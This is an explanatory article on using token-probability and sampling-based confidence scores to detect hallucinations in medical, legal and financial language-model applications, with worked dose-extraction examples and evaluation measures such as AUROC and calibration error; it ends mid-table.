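# Confidence scores for detecting hallucination in specialised language-model applications

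## What is a hallucination in a specialised application?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. A hallucination is a passage of such text that reads fluently but is false or has no basis in the material the model should have relied on. Hospitals, banks, law firms and software companies use language models for specialised work, where a hallucination can do harm and be hard to notice. One way to catch hallucinations is to give each output a confidence score, a number meant to track how likely the output is to be correct. Many such scores take almost no extra computation because they come from probabilities the model already calculates as it writes. An answer with a low score can then go to a person or to a fixed procedure before it reaches the user. Whether this works depends on what those probabilities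 measure and on what people count as a hallucination.

### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one, such as the name of a drug, often takes several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the user's input and the text so far. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the token distribution. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all the probability will be on "day" after "take one tablet three times a", but it may be spread over dozens of drugs after "the patient should take".

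The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0. With natural logarithms, 0.9 becomes about −0.11, 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.6, so the further below zero the number lies, the less the model favoured that token. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole response is a product. For an input $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

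$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability below one in a billion, even though no single token was doubtful. The sum of the log-probabilities, about −21, is easier to handle, and practical scores usually also correct for length.

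Anyone with a model's weights can also compute these numbers for a finished text by running it back through the model. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, using responses in which human annotators had already marked the hallucinations.

A language model generates text without checking it against a record of facts. Many applications add relevant documents to the input (retrieval-augmented generation), which changes the probabilities, but the model still produces a distribution over tokens. Its output tends to be true only to the extent that training and the input have made true continuations more probable than false ones.

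### False about the world, or unsupported by the document

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-year-old woman, 28 weeks pregnant, who arrives at an emergency department with fever and chills. Staff take a specimen to test for Lyme disease. A model recommended tetracycline as the next best step. This is factually wrong because the safe and effective treatment in pregnancy is amoxicillin.

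Now suppose that the task is to summarise her record, and the model writes that she tested positive for Lyme disease. The record shows only that staff took a specimen. She may well have the disease, but the record does not support the claim, and a doctor who reads the summary instead of the record will take it for a finding. Conversely, if a nurse wrote down the wrong week of pregnancy, a faithful summary will repeat the error.

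The older sense of "hallucination" is tied to a source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any span that the source didn't support, whether or not the span was true. Once models could answer questions without a source document, the word increasingly came to mean a false statement. The same answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then, when a user asks for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher in general question answering might not.

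Surveys have settled on labels for two kinds of hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that departs from what the user supplied. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, combine both in one definition: fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence.

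Liu and colleagues try to improve on a list with a scheme in which the evaluator first chooses a reference (a source document, a database, the real world) and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each factual claim in an output is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This is useful because anyone who reports a hallucination rate has to name the reference. In a clinic, however, the definition could miss unsupported claims. If the reference is the pregnant woman's record, "she tested positive" might be unknown because the record neither confirms nor rules it out. The claim would then not count as a hallucination unless the evaluator also stipulates that the record is complete, which they probably should for clinical summaries.

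*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, which measures hallucination only against the model's input and training data. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. This definition is sensible for someone trying to repair the model, but it suits a hospital less well, since accurately reproducing a withdrawn guideline does not help a patient treated under it. Kim and colleagues list outdated references among the main kinds of medical hallucination. For specialised applications, the broad definition is more useful because it covers both false statements about the world and statements the document does not support.

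### Hallucination and error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) treats hallucinations as a special case of errors, those that are plausible falsehoods. As an example, the paper reports asking a leading open-source model three times for the first author's date of birth, with a request to answer only if it was known. The model answered 3 July (or 7 March, if "03-07" is read month first), 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, though each would have looked plausible on its own.

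Other failures are harder to call hallucinations. Kim and colleagues describe a model that reviewed a cancer patient's laboratory results but left out a markedly raised lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The omission is dangerous, but the model asserted nothing false. Liu and colleagues exclude failures of planning, in which a system has the correct facts but still acts badly. The boundary is unclear, though, because Alansari and Luqman count the answer 50 to "5+5x5" as a hallucination, while most people would call it an arithmetic error.

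Most researchers do not test confidence scores against hallucinations. Agnimo and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations mostly used broader targets, such as correctness or general quality. The reason is practical, since a program can mark a multiple-choice exam in seconds, but it takes a trained reader to check whether a patient's file supports each sentence of a summary. Many of the studies relevant to specialised domains therefore use wrong answers as a stand-in for hallucinations. This works reasonably well for short factual questions, because a wrong answer to "which drug?" is usually a plausible falsehood. It works much less well for summaries and reports, where an unsupported sentence may happen to be true and there is no answer key to check it against.

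### What makes an application domain-specific

A domain-specific application uses a language model for tasks in one field, such as drafting discharge summaries, assigning billing codes or extracting figures from annual reports. The model may be a general one given suitable instructions, or one trained further on texts from that field.

Specialised applications differ most obviously in vocabulary. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" differ by a couple of letters and mean opposite things, and a sentence with the wrong one reads just as smoothly. Kim and colleagues note that medical hallucinations tend to use correct terminology and apparently coherent logic, so it takes an expert to recognise them. Many user questions also concern rare topics. Training data may contain thousands of passages on the common cold and a handful on a given metabolic disorder, and Bang and colleagues name such thin coverage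 as a source of fabricated answers.

Specialised applications also tend to require output in a fixed form, such as a code, a date, a dose or an entry in a database field. In the ICD-10 system of diagnosis codes, E10 stands for type 1 diabetes and E11 for type 2. A model that writes the wrong digit still produces a well-formed code, and there is no surrounding sentence to reveal the mistake. Fixed forms do make confidence scores easier to apply, because it is clear which few tokens state the fact.

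Some errors do far more harm than others. A clumsy phrase in a discharge letter is harmless, but a missed penicillin allergy can kill, so a hospital learns little from an accuracy of 95% until someone looks at the other 5%. For roughly this reason, Kim and colleagues had physicians grade the hallucinations they found on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic).

The person reading the output often cannot tell that it contains a hallucination. Most patients lack the training to check medical advice. Professionals have the training, but they don't always have time to check or suspect that they need to. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites an example in which a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that the lawyers had believed were real. Any of them could have looked the cases up. Confidence scores are attractive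 because a low score beside an answer might prompt someone to check it.

### Counting hallucinations in medicine

Medicine has some of the most detailed counts of hallucinations. Kim and colleagues define a medical hallucination broadly, as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", but they count a narrower set of errors. In the revised version of their study, they ran 11 models on the seven tasks of a benchmark called Med-HALT. Three tasks test reasoning by asking the model to judge a randomly chosen exam answer presented as correct, notice that none of the offered options is right, or deal with a nonsensical question. The other four test recall of the literature, for example by asking for a paper's title from its number in PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, or for its web link from the title.

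The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the models with medical training. The typical medical model therefore hallucinated about twice as often as the typical general-purpose one.

Kim and colleagues conclude that broad language ability probably matters more than medical training data, but their comparison does not fully support this. The medical models in the first version of the study, PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, were all adapted from early LLaMA models and were compared with much newer commercial systems, so the gap mixes the effects of specialisation, age and size. Four of the seven tasks also ask for bibliographic details from memory. A made-up link is clearly a hallucination, but few clinicians depend on a model to recall such details.

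The study's first version also included a test closer to clinical work, in which seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise read five models' responses to 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Depending on the model, hallucination rates ranged from 0 to 22% for proposing a diagnosis and reached 24.6% for putting the events of the case in order. The models did worse at keeping track of what the text said and when things happened than at diagnosis, which sounds harder.

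Such labels involve judgement. Kim and colleagues reproduce an example in which a patient denies any "edema" and the summary records that she denies "leg swelling". This is labelled a hallucination because edema can affect any part of the body, though many doctors would accept the summary's wording.

Another reason rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare is that they depend on the choice of questions. On *MHB*, a benchmark of complex clinical tasks, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 29.1% for the best model they tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, and above 57% for some open-source models. Their questions contain traps such as fabricated data and guidelines that do not exist. The test set in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes 131 prompts that made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time, so a rate of 100% on those prompts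 reflects how they were chosen at least as much as how the models perform.

These percentages are all out of date. Kim and colleagues' revised study includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma, both from 2025, and stronger models have since been released. General models still seem to have an advantage over specialised ones. According to heise's *Medicine*, a news report on a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus beat two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in all three areas tested. The 76.6% and 51.3% are best read as 2025 results rather than as a current error rate for planning.

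### From unsure words to unsure facts

The argument for using token probabilities to measure confidence is that a model that is uncertain about its words may also be uncertain about its facts. In the birthday example, three attempts produced three different dates. If training had fixed the date firmly, most of the probability would have been on one answer and the attempts would have agreed. The disagreement suggests that the probability was spread across many dates, and a score that measured this spread would have flagged every wrong answer.

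But these are probabilities of words, and they can be low when a statement is correct or high when it is false. In an invented example, a model is about to state, correctly, that a patient takes a drug twice a day. It puts 0.45 on "twice", 0.35 on "two" (as in "two times a day") and 0.15 on the opening of the abbreviation "b.i.d.". The three wordings give the correct fact a total probability of 0.95, but the word that appears has only 0.45. The same model might recommend tetracycline to the pregnant woman with a probability of 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would then stop the correct dose and let the wrong drug through. Alansari and Luqman identify confident wrong answers as a standard weakness of detection by uncertainty. The outdated Olympics answer shows how ordinary such errors can be, since a model that accurately reproduces old training data would be expected to concentrate its probability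 on the old answer.

Statements that a document doesn't support are a further difficulty for confidence scores, and there is some direct evidence of this. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty, many of them based on token probabilities. On short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, every family of methods separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. On responses that had to stick to a supplied text, the families came much closer to chance, and for one of the three models the best predictor of a hallucination was the length of the response. The models were small and old (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2), so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a model can give a high probability to a statement that is common in similar documents, whether or not it appears in the supplied one.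 For example, "She tested positive" often follows a mention of a test in medical records.

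## How is a confidence score computed?

Each token in an output has a probability, and a program has to reduce these probabilities to a single number before comparing that number with a threshold. The simplest scores take an average, the minimum or the maximum. Some recent detectors use one well-chosen token or train a small network on the whole sequence, and other methods ignore token probabilities and query the model again.

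### Scores from the tokens the model chose

Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gave to the $t$-th token of its output, and $T$ the number of tokens. The raw sequence probability is the product of all the $p_t$. As Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out, it penalises a long answer relative to a shorter one with the same meaning. Taking the $T$-th root corrects for length and gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here simply the sequence probability:

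$$P_{\text{seq}} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

A sequence probability of 0.9 means the output was as probable as one of the same length in which every token had probability 0.9. Perplexity is the reciprocal, $1/P_{\text{seq}}$. It starts at 1 and rises with uncertainty, so a perplexity of 4 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one in four. Sequence probability and perplexity rank answers identically, so there is no point in testing both.

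The minimum token probability, $P_{\min} = \min_t p_t$, keeps only the least probable token in the output. Span probability is the geometric mean again, but only over the set $S$ of tokens that carry the fact in question:

$$P_{\text{span}} = \Big(\prod_{t \in S} p_t\Big)^{1/|S|}.$$

### How formatting hides a doubtful token

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read referral letters and return each drug's dose as a database entry. One entry has ten tokens. Eight of them are brackets, quotation marks and the name of the field, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. The other two are the dose, and the model gives "50" a probability of 0.40 and "mg" 0.90.

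The raw sequence probability is $0.99^8 \times 0.40 \times 0.90 \approx 0.33$. The sequence probability is the tenth root of this, about 0.90. The span probability of the dose is $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.90} = 0.60$, and the minimum is 0.40. If the hospital accepts every entry that scores above 0.85 into its database, it would accept this dose using the sequence probability but reject it using either the span probability or the minimum.

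Logarithms show why. If $k$ of the $T$ tokens carry the fact, and $P_{\text{form}}$ is the geometric mean over the remaining tokens, then

$$\log P_{\text{seq}} = \frac{k}{T}\,\log P_{\text{span}} + \Big(1-\frac{k}{T}\Big)\log P_{\text{form}} .$$

The dose therefore has only a fifth of the weight. With 48 formatting tokens around the same two dose tokens, the dose would have 4% of the weight and the sequence probability would rise to 0.97, although the probabilities of the dose tokens would be unchanged. Even if the probability of "50" dropped tenfold, to 0.04, the ten-token entry would still score 0.71. Researchers have found the same masking of low-probability tokens in real extractions from financial documents.

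The minimum avoids this dilution, but a low probability on an unimportant token lowers it just as much as one on an important token. In a second entry, for example, the model might give both dose tokens 0.99 but give only 0.30 to the field name it writes, because the field could be called either "dose" or "dosage".

| Score | Doubtful dose | Firm dose, doubtful field name |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.27 |
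| Sequence probability | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Perplexity | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Span probability of the dose | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Every score except span probability ranks the doubtful dose as the safer entry. But span probability requires someone to specify which tokens state the fact. A program can find those tokens by position in a database entry, but in a paragraph about a patient it is much less clear where each fact begins and ends.

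When nobody has marked the span, whether the sequence probability or the minimum works better depends on the task. Bouchard and Chauhan of CVS Health compared the two on six question sets with Gemini 1.0 Pro. The minimum did better on four sets of factual and multiple-choice questions, and the sequence probability did better on two sets of arithmetic word problems. They did not test extraction or summarisation, the tasks for which the dose example matters most.

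### Scores from the tokens the model did not choose

A probability of 0.40 leaves open where the other 0.60 went. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary $V$ at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v).$$

The entropy $H_t$ is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across tokens. Raising $e$ to the power $H_t$ gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to picture. The top-two margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, so a margin near 0 means the two are nearly tied.

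These two measures can disagree. If the model's alternatives to "50" are "25" with probability 0.35 and "100" with 0.25, the margin is only 0.05 and the entropy is 1.08, equivalent to about three equally likely options. If the alternatives are instead sixty tokens with probability 0.01 each, the margin is 0.39 but the entropy is 3.13, equivalent to about 23 options. The first case is more doubtful by margin, but the second is more doubtful by entropy. Neither formula accounts for what the tokens mean. A pharmacist would probably worry more about the first case, because three different doses are three different prescriptions, while many of the sixty tokens might be other ways to begin the same statement.

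Entropy also comes as one number per token, so it needs averaging in turn, and the average has the same weakness as sequence probability. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, try to repair this by combining the mean with the maximum. They first collect the token entropies of answers that a person or a judging model has found free of hallucination. For a new answer, they look up the fraction $\hat F_0$ of those reference entropies that lie at or below its mean entropy $\bar h$, and the fraction at or below its maximum $h_{\max}$. The score is

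$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})},$$

and a high value points to a hallucination. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score performed best among the methods that need only one answer and the token probabilities. It was also statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample several answers. In the dose example the maximum would register the spike at "50", though it would register the hesitation over "dosage" too.

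### First-token confidence

When a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?", the first token of the name largely commits it to an author. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore compute entropy at that position and ignore the rest of the answer. The model writes one answer, taking the most probable token at every step. A program skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" until it reaches the first token with content. It takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy $H$. First-token confidence is

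$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all hundred are equally likely. It is not the probability that the answer is correct. An even split between two tokens is a clear sign of doubt but still scores 0.85, and the three rival doses score 0.77. Users therefore have to choose a threshold from data, as Gabriel and Wang also advise.

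The score was tested on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered from memory, and a larger model graded the answers. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the six combinations of model and question set, AUROC was 0.820 for first-token confidence, 0.793 for agreement in meaning with ten further samples, and 0.700 for the confidence the models stated when asked.

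First-token confidence ranked first in five of the six combinations and trailed stated confidence by 0.002 in the sixth. Its lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matched. Combining both signals raised the AUROC by just 0.021 on average, so on such questions ten extra answers added little to first-token confidence.

It is less clear that the result depends on using the first token. Gabriel and Wang did not compare it with sequence probability or minimum token probability, which may carry much the same information in an answer of two or three tokens. The model's uncertainty can also appear later in a word. If a tokeniser splits "hypertension" and "hypotension" after "hyp", the first token will have a high probability even when the model's probability is divided between these opposite diagnoses. In a long report,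 the first token's probability can hardly indicate whether a dose three paragraphs later is correct.

### HALT: log-probabilities as a time series

In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) train a small neural network to find patterns in the whole list of log-probabilities, which they treat as a time series (a sequence of measurements in which order matters). The network may then distinguish an answer where confidence drops sharply for three tokens in the middle from one where it is mildly low throughout, even if the averages are the same.

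For each token, the detector receives 20 log-probabilities, those of the chosen token and its 19 strongest alternatives. A program adds five derived numbers:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities;
- the rank of the chosen token among the alternatives;
- the entropy of the 20 tokens;
- the entropy of the alternatives alone;
- the change, since the previous token, in how evenly the probability is split between the chosen token and its strongest rival.

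A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes these 25 numbers per token forwards and backwards through the text, so its internal state at each position depends on the text on either side. The detector then selects the 15% of positions where this state is largest, averages the states there, and converts the result into a probability of hallucination. Averaging only these positions keeps long stretches of routine tokens from masking a few uncertain ones.

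To test HALT, Shapiro and colleagues merged four existing labelled datasets into a benchmark of ten capabilities, from summarisation to mathematics. They counted reasoning errors as hallucinations, such as including a carrot in a tally of fruit. They trained the detector on about 60,000 responses from only four of the capabilities, but used examples from all ten to choose settings and a threshold. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of a detector's separate scores on hallucinated and sound responses. With log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 67.0 out of 100. Lettuce, a text classifier thirty times its size, scored 64.0, and perplexity scored 34.0.

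Perplexity's score understates how well it detects hallucination. A detector that gives every response the same verdict scores 32.7 on this benchmark, and with a single threshold perplexity was evidently doing nearly the same. AUROC needs no threshold, and on RAGTruth, where models worked from supplied material, it was 0.63 for perplexity and 0.71 for HALT. The gap was wider on FAVA, a set of knowledge-heavy questions, at 0.46 against 0.61. The study's comparison with models trained on summary statistics of the log-probabilities is better evidence for the time-series idea. The best of those models scored 43.0. A text classifier trained on the same responses as HALT scored 61.9, which suggests that the log-probabilities contain information that the wording does not.

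For applications that work from documents, however, the text classifier may be the better choice. Lettuce scored higher than HALT on turning data into text (83.4 against 72.9) and on question answering (77.3 against 74.1), the kinds of task it was trained on. HALT also transfers poorly between models. The score of the detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities fell from 67.0 to 54.0 when it was tested on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. A hospital that changes its language model would need to train a new detector, which takes minutes on one graphics processor.

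The main results are also harder to interpret because most of the labelled responses came from other models, and Shapiro and colleagues ran them through Llama to obtain log-probabilities. When Llama wrote its own answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.90 on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, to 0.59 on news summaries. The weak result on summaries fits Agnimo and colleagues' earlier finding that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a document supports a statement.

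### Asking the model about its answer

A user can also ask the model for a confidence score directly. For stated confidence, the user instructs the model to add a number, say from 0 to 100, to its answer. Alternatively, the user can show the model its own answer in a second request and ask whether it is true. Bouchard and Chauhan score the replies "Correct", "I am not sure" and "Incorrect" as 1, 0.5 and 0. Where log-probabilities are available, a program can instead use the probability of the word "True" as the score.

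Early results were poor. On one of Bouchard and Chauhan's sets of arithmetic problems, the better of two judging models reached an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance, while the best sampling method reached 0.88. Newer models seem to do much better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on the same TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence reached 0.937 for Claude and 0.956 for DeepSeek, and asking whether the answer was true reached 0.959 for Claude and 0.920 for DeepSeek.

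Those figures come from 99 questions, of which Sonnet got eight wrong and DeepSeek nine, so a few different answers could have changed them noticeably. They are still far above the 0.700 that Gabriel and Wang measured on small models. Stated confidence may have a poor reputation partly because of the models researchers had at the time.

A confidence score stated by the model is generated text, and it depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request, in one version asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from 1. Depending on the model and the wording, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. In a hospital that withholds every answer scoring below 0.8, the wording of the request would determine whether up to 9% of answers were shown.

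### Asking the same question several times

Self-consistency replaces the model's opinion of its answer with a small experiment. The model answers the question again $m$ times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the score is the share of these samples that match the original answer $y$:

$$\text{SC}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,y_j = y\,].$$

Exact matching works for codes, dates and other answers with a single correct form. In free text, it treats differences in wording as disagreement, so "twice a day" and its abbreviation "b.i.d." would count as conflicting answers.

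Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning first. A second, smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares the answers, and two answers belong to the same group $C$ if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups,

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of answers in the group. Suppose that 20 samples contain "twice a day" nine times, "two times a day" seven times, "b.i.d." three times and "once a day" once. As strings they have an entropy of 1.16. Grouped by meaning, nineteen agree and one does not, and the entropy falls to 0.20. Bouchard and Chauhan turn this into a confidence score by dividing by the logarithm of the number of answers and subtracting the result from 1, which here gives 0.93.

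Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, however many samples are taken. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below that of stated confidence. Three samples can produce only four different scores, so ten would probably have ranked the answers better.

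The amount of computation these methods need differs by an order of magnitude. The following table lists the number of calls each method makes to the main model, including the one that produces the answer, assuming ten extra samples for methods that need them.

| Score | Model calls per answer | Other computation | Needs log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, minimum or span probability, entropy, margin, first-token confidence | 1 | Arithmetic | Yes |
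| HALT | 1 | Small network, trained for each model | Yes |
| Stated confidence | 1 | A few extra tokens | No |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 2 | None | No |
| Self-consistency | 11 | String comparison | No |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | Comparisons by a second model | No |

The extra samples can run in parallel, so they add more to the bill than to the waiting time.

### When the provider hides the log-probabilities

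Everything in the first two rows of the table is out of reach if the company that runs the model does not release log-probabilities. Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, tried to measure the loss with a detector called ECLIPSE. Its main idea addresses the problem of statements that are probable in general but absent from the document. For an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ with evidence $E$, it computes

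$$\Delta L = \log p(A \mid Q, E) - \log p(A \mid Q),$$

the amount by which the evidence raises the log-probability of the answer. If the model finds "revenue rose to $94 billion" just as probable without the annual report as with it, the report probably doesn't support the figure. ECLIPSE combines this difference with the two log-probabilities behind it, semantic entropy from ten samples and a few related quantities in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning weighted inputs into a probability. Each answer takes 12 model calls, so access to log-probabilities does not by itself make a method cheap.

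Singha wrote 100 questions with evidence from company filings and earnings calls. Each question had a correct answer and a false one made by altering a number, swapping a name, reversing a claim or inventing a fact, which gave 200 items. With log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo, ECLIPSE reached an AUROC of 0.89, while semantic entropy alone reached 0.50. Singha then ran ECLIPSE on Claude 3 Haiku, which does not provide log-probabilities, and substituted rough guesses based on properties of the answer, and the AUROC fell to 0.59.

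The drop from 0.89 to 0.59 is a weak estimate of how much log-probabilities help detection. Singha acknowledges that the model changed along with the access to log-probabilities, and the second test used 800 items instead of 200. Both models are also several generations old. The tests also somewhat favoured the detector, because one of its inputs includes a penalty for answers that contradict the evidence, and Singha made many of the false answers in close to that way.

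The 0.50 for semantic entropy probably results from the study's design. The ten samples depend only on the question and the evidence, which the correct and the false answer share, so their entropy could hardly distinguish the two. This also weakens the study's main result, a 92% cut in hallucinations. When each method accepted the 60 answers it rated safest, 2 of ECLIPSE's were false, compared with 26 of semantic entropy's, but semantic entropy was performing close to chance. The study does show that ECLIPSE needs real log-probabilities. How much a developer loses by switching to a method designed to work without them remains unmeasured.

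Many developers now have to make that switch. Shapiro and colleagues chose 20 log-probabilities per token partly because most providers' interfaces allow that many, but several of the leading commercial models no longer do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers who want token-based scores from OpenAI therefore have to give up the strongest models and the reasoning, which may leave them with more errors to detect.

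Google has also stopped returning log-probabilities for its newest models. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A year later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why they were missing when Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply was that the change was intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". Anthropic does not supply them either. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the log-probability field as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a program may request log-probabilities and receive neither the numbers nor an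 error message.

A provider that nominally offers log-probabilities may not return them when the model has to follow a fixed output format, which is where they would be most useful. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported that the log-probabilities always came back empty in this setting. This is one user's experience with older models, but anyone who plans to compute a span probability for a database field should first check that the log-probabilities are returned.

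Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have none of these restrictions. They can also partly work around a closed provider's restrictions, because a developer can run the closed model's answer through an open model and read the log-probabilities there. HALT's main results come from a similar arrangement, in which Llama scored text that other models wrote. The scores then measure the answer's probability under the open model, so they would not show the closed model's own uncertainty about a dose, for example.

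## How is a confidence score tested?

To test a confidence score, a researcher needs the score for each answer in a test set and a label that records whether the answer was correct. The test can then measure discrimination and calibration, and a score can have either property without the other. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the score matches the frequency of correct answers. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

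### The main measures

Take a test set of $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has the score $s_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen correct answer and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged.

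To measure calibration, the researcher sorts the answers into $M$ groups of similar score, called bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin $B_m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is the average score and $\text{acc}_m$ the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average score. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by bin size:

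$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and label, so lower is better, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

Readers should check which of these two properties a paper reports, because some papers call a high AUROC "good calibration". In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word much more broadly, treating clichéd stories and needless refusals as forms of miscalibration. Developers often report neither property. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,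 and found no calibration results in any.

### A thousand answers

Suppose the hospital that extracts doses from referral letters tests its model on 1,000 letters. The model gives 800 answers a score of 0.95, and 40 of these are wrong. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.70, and 60 of these are wrong. Accuracy is 760/800 = 0.95 in the first group and 140/200 = 0.70 in the second, so the score is perfectly calibrated and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

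The 900 correct and 100 wrong answers form 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 760 × 60 = 45,600 of them. Another 38,800 pairs are tied and count half. AUROC is therefore (45,600 + 19,400)/90,000, or about 0.72. The Brier score is 0.08.

If a pharmacist checks every answer in the low group, they will find 60 of the 100 errors and also review 140 correct doses. The other 40 errors go into the database with a score of 0.95. The scores are still calibrated, since a score of 0.95 means that one answer in twenty is wrong.

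Two other scores for the same answers are useful to compare with this one. The first is 0.90 for every answer, and the second is the original score minus 0.30.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 |
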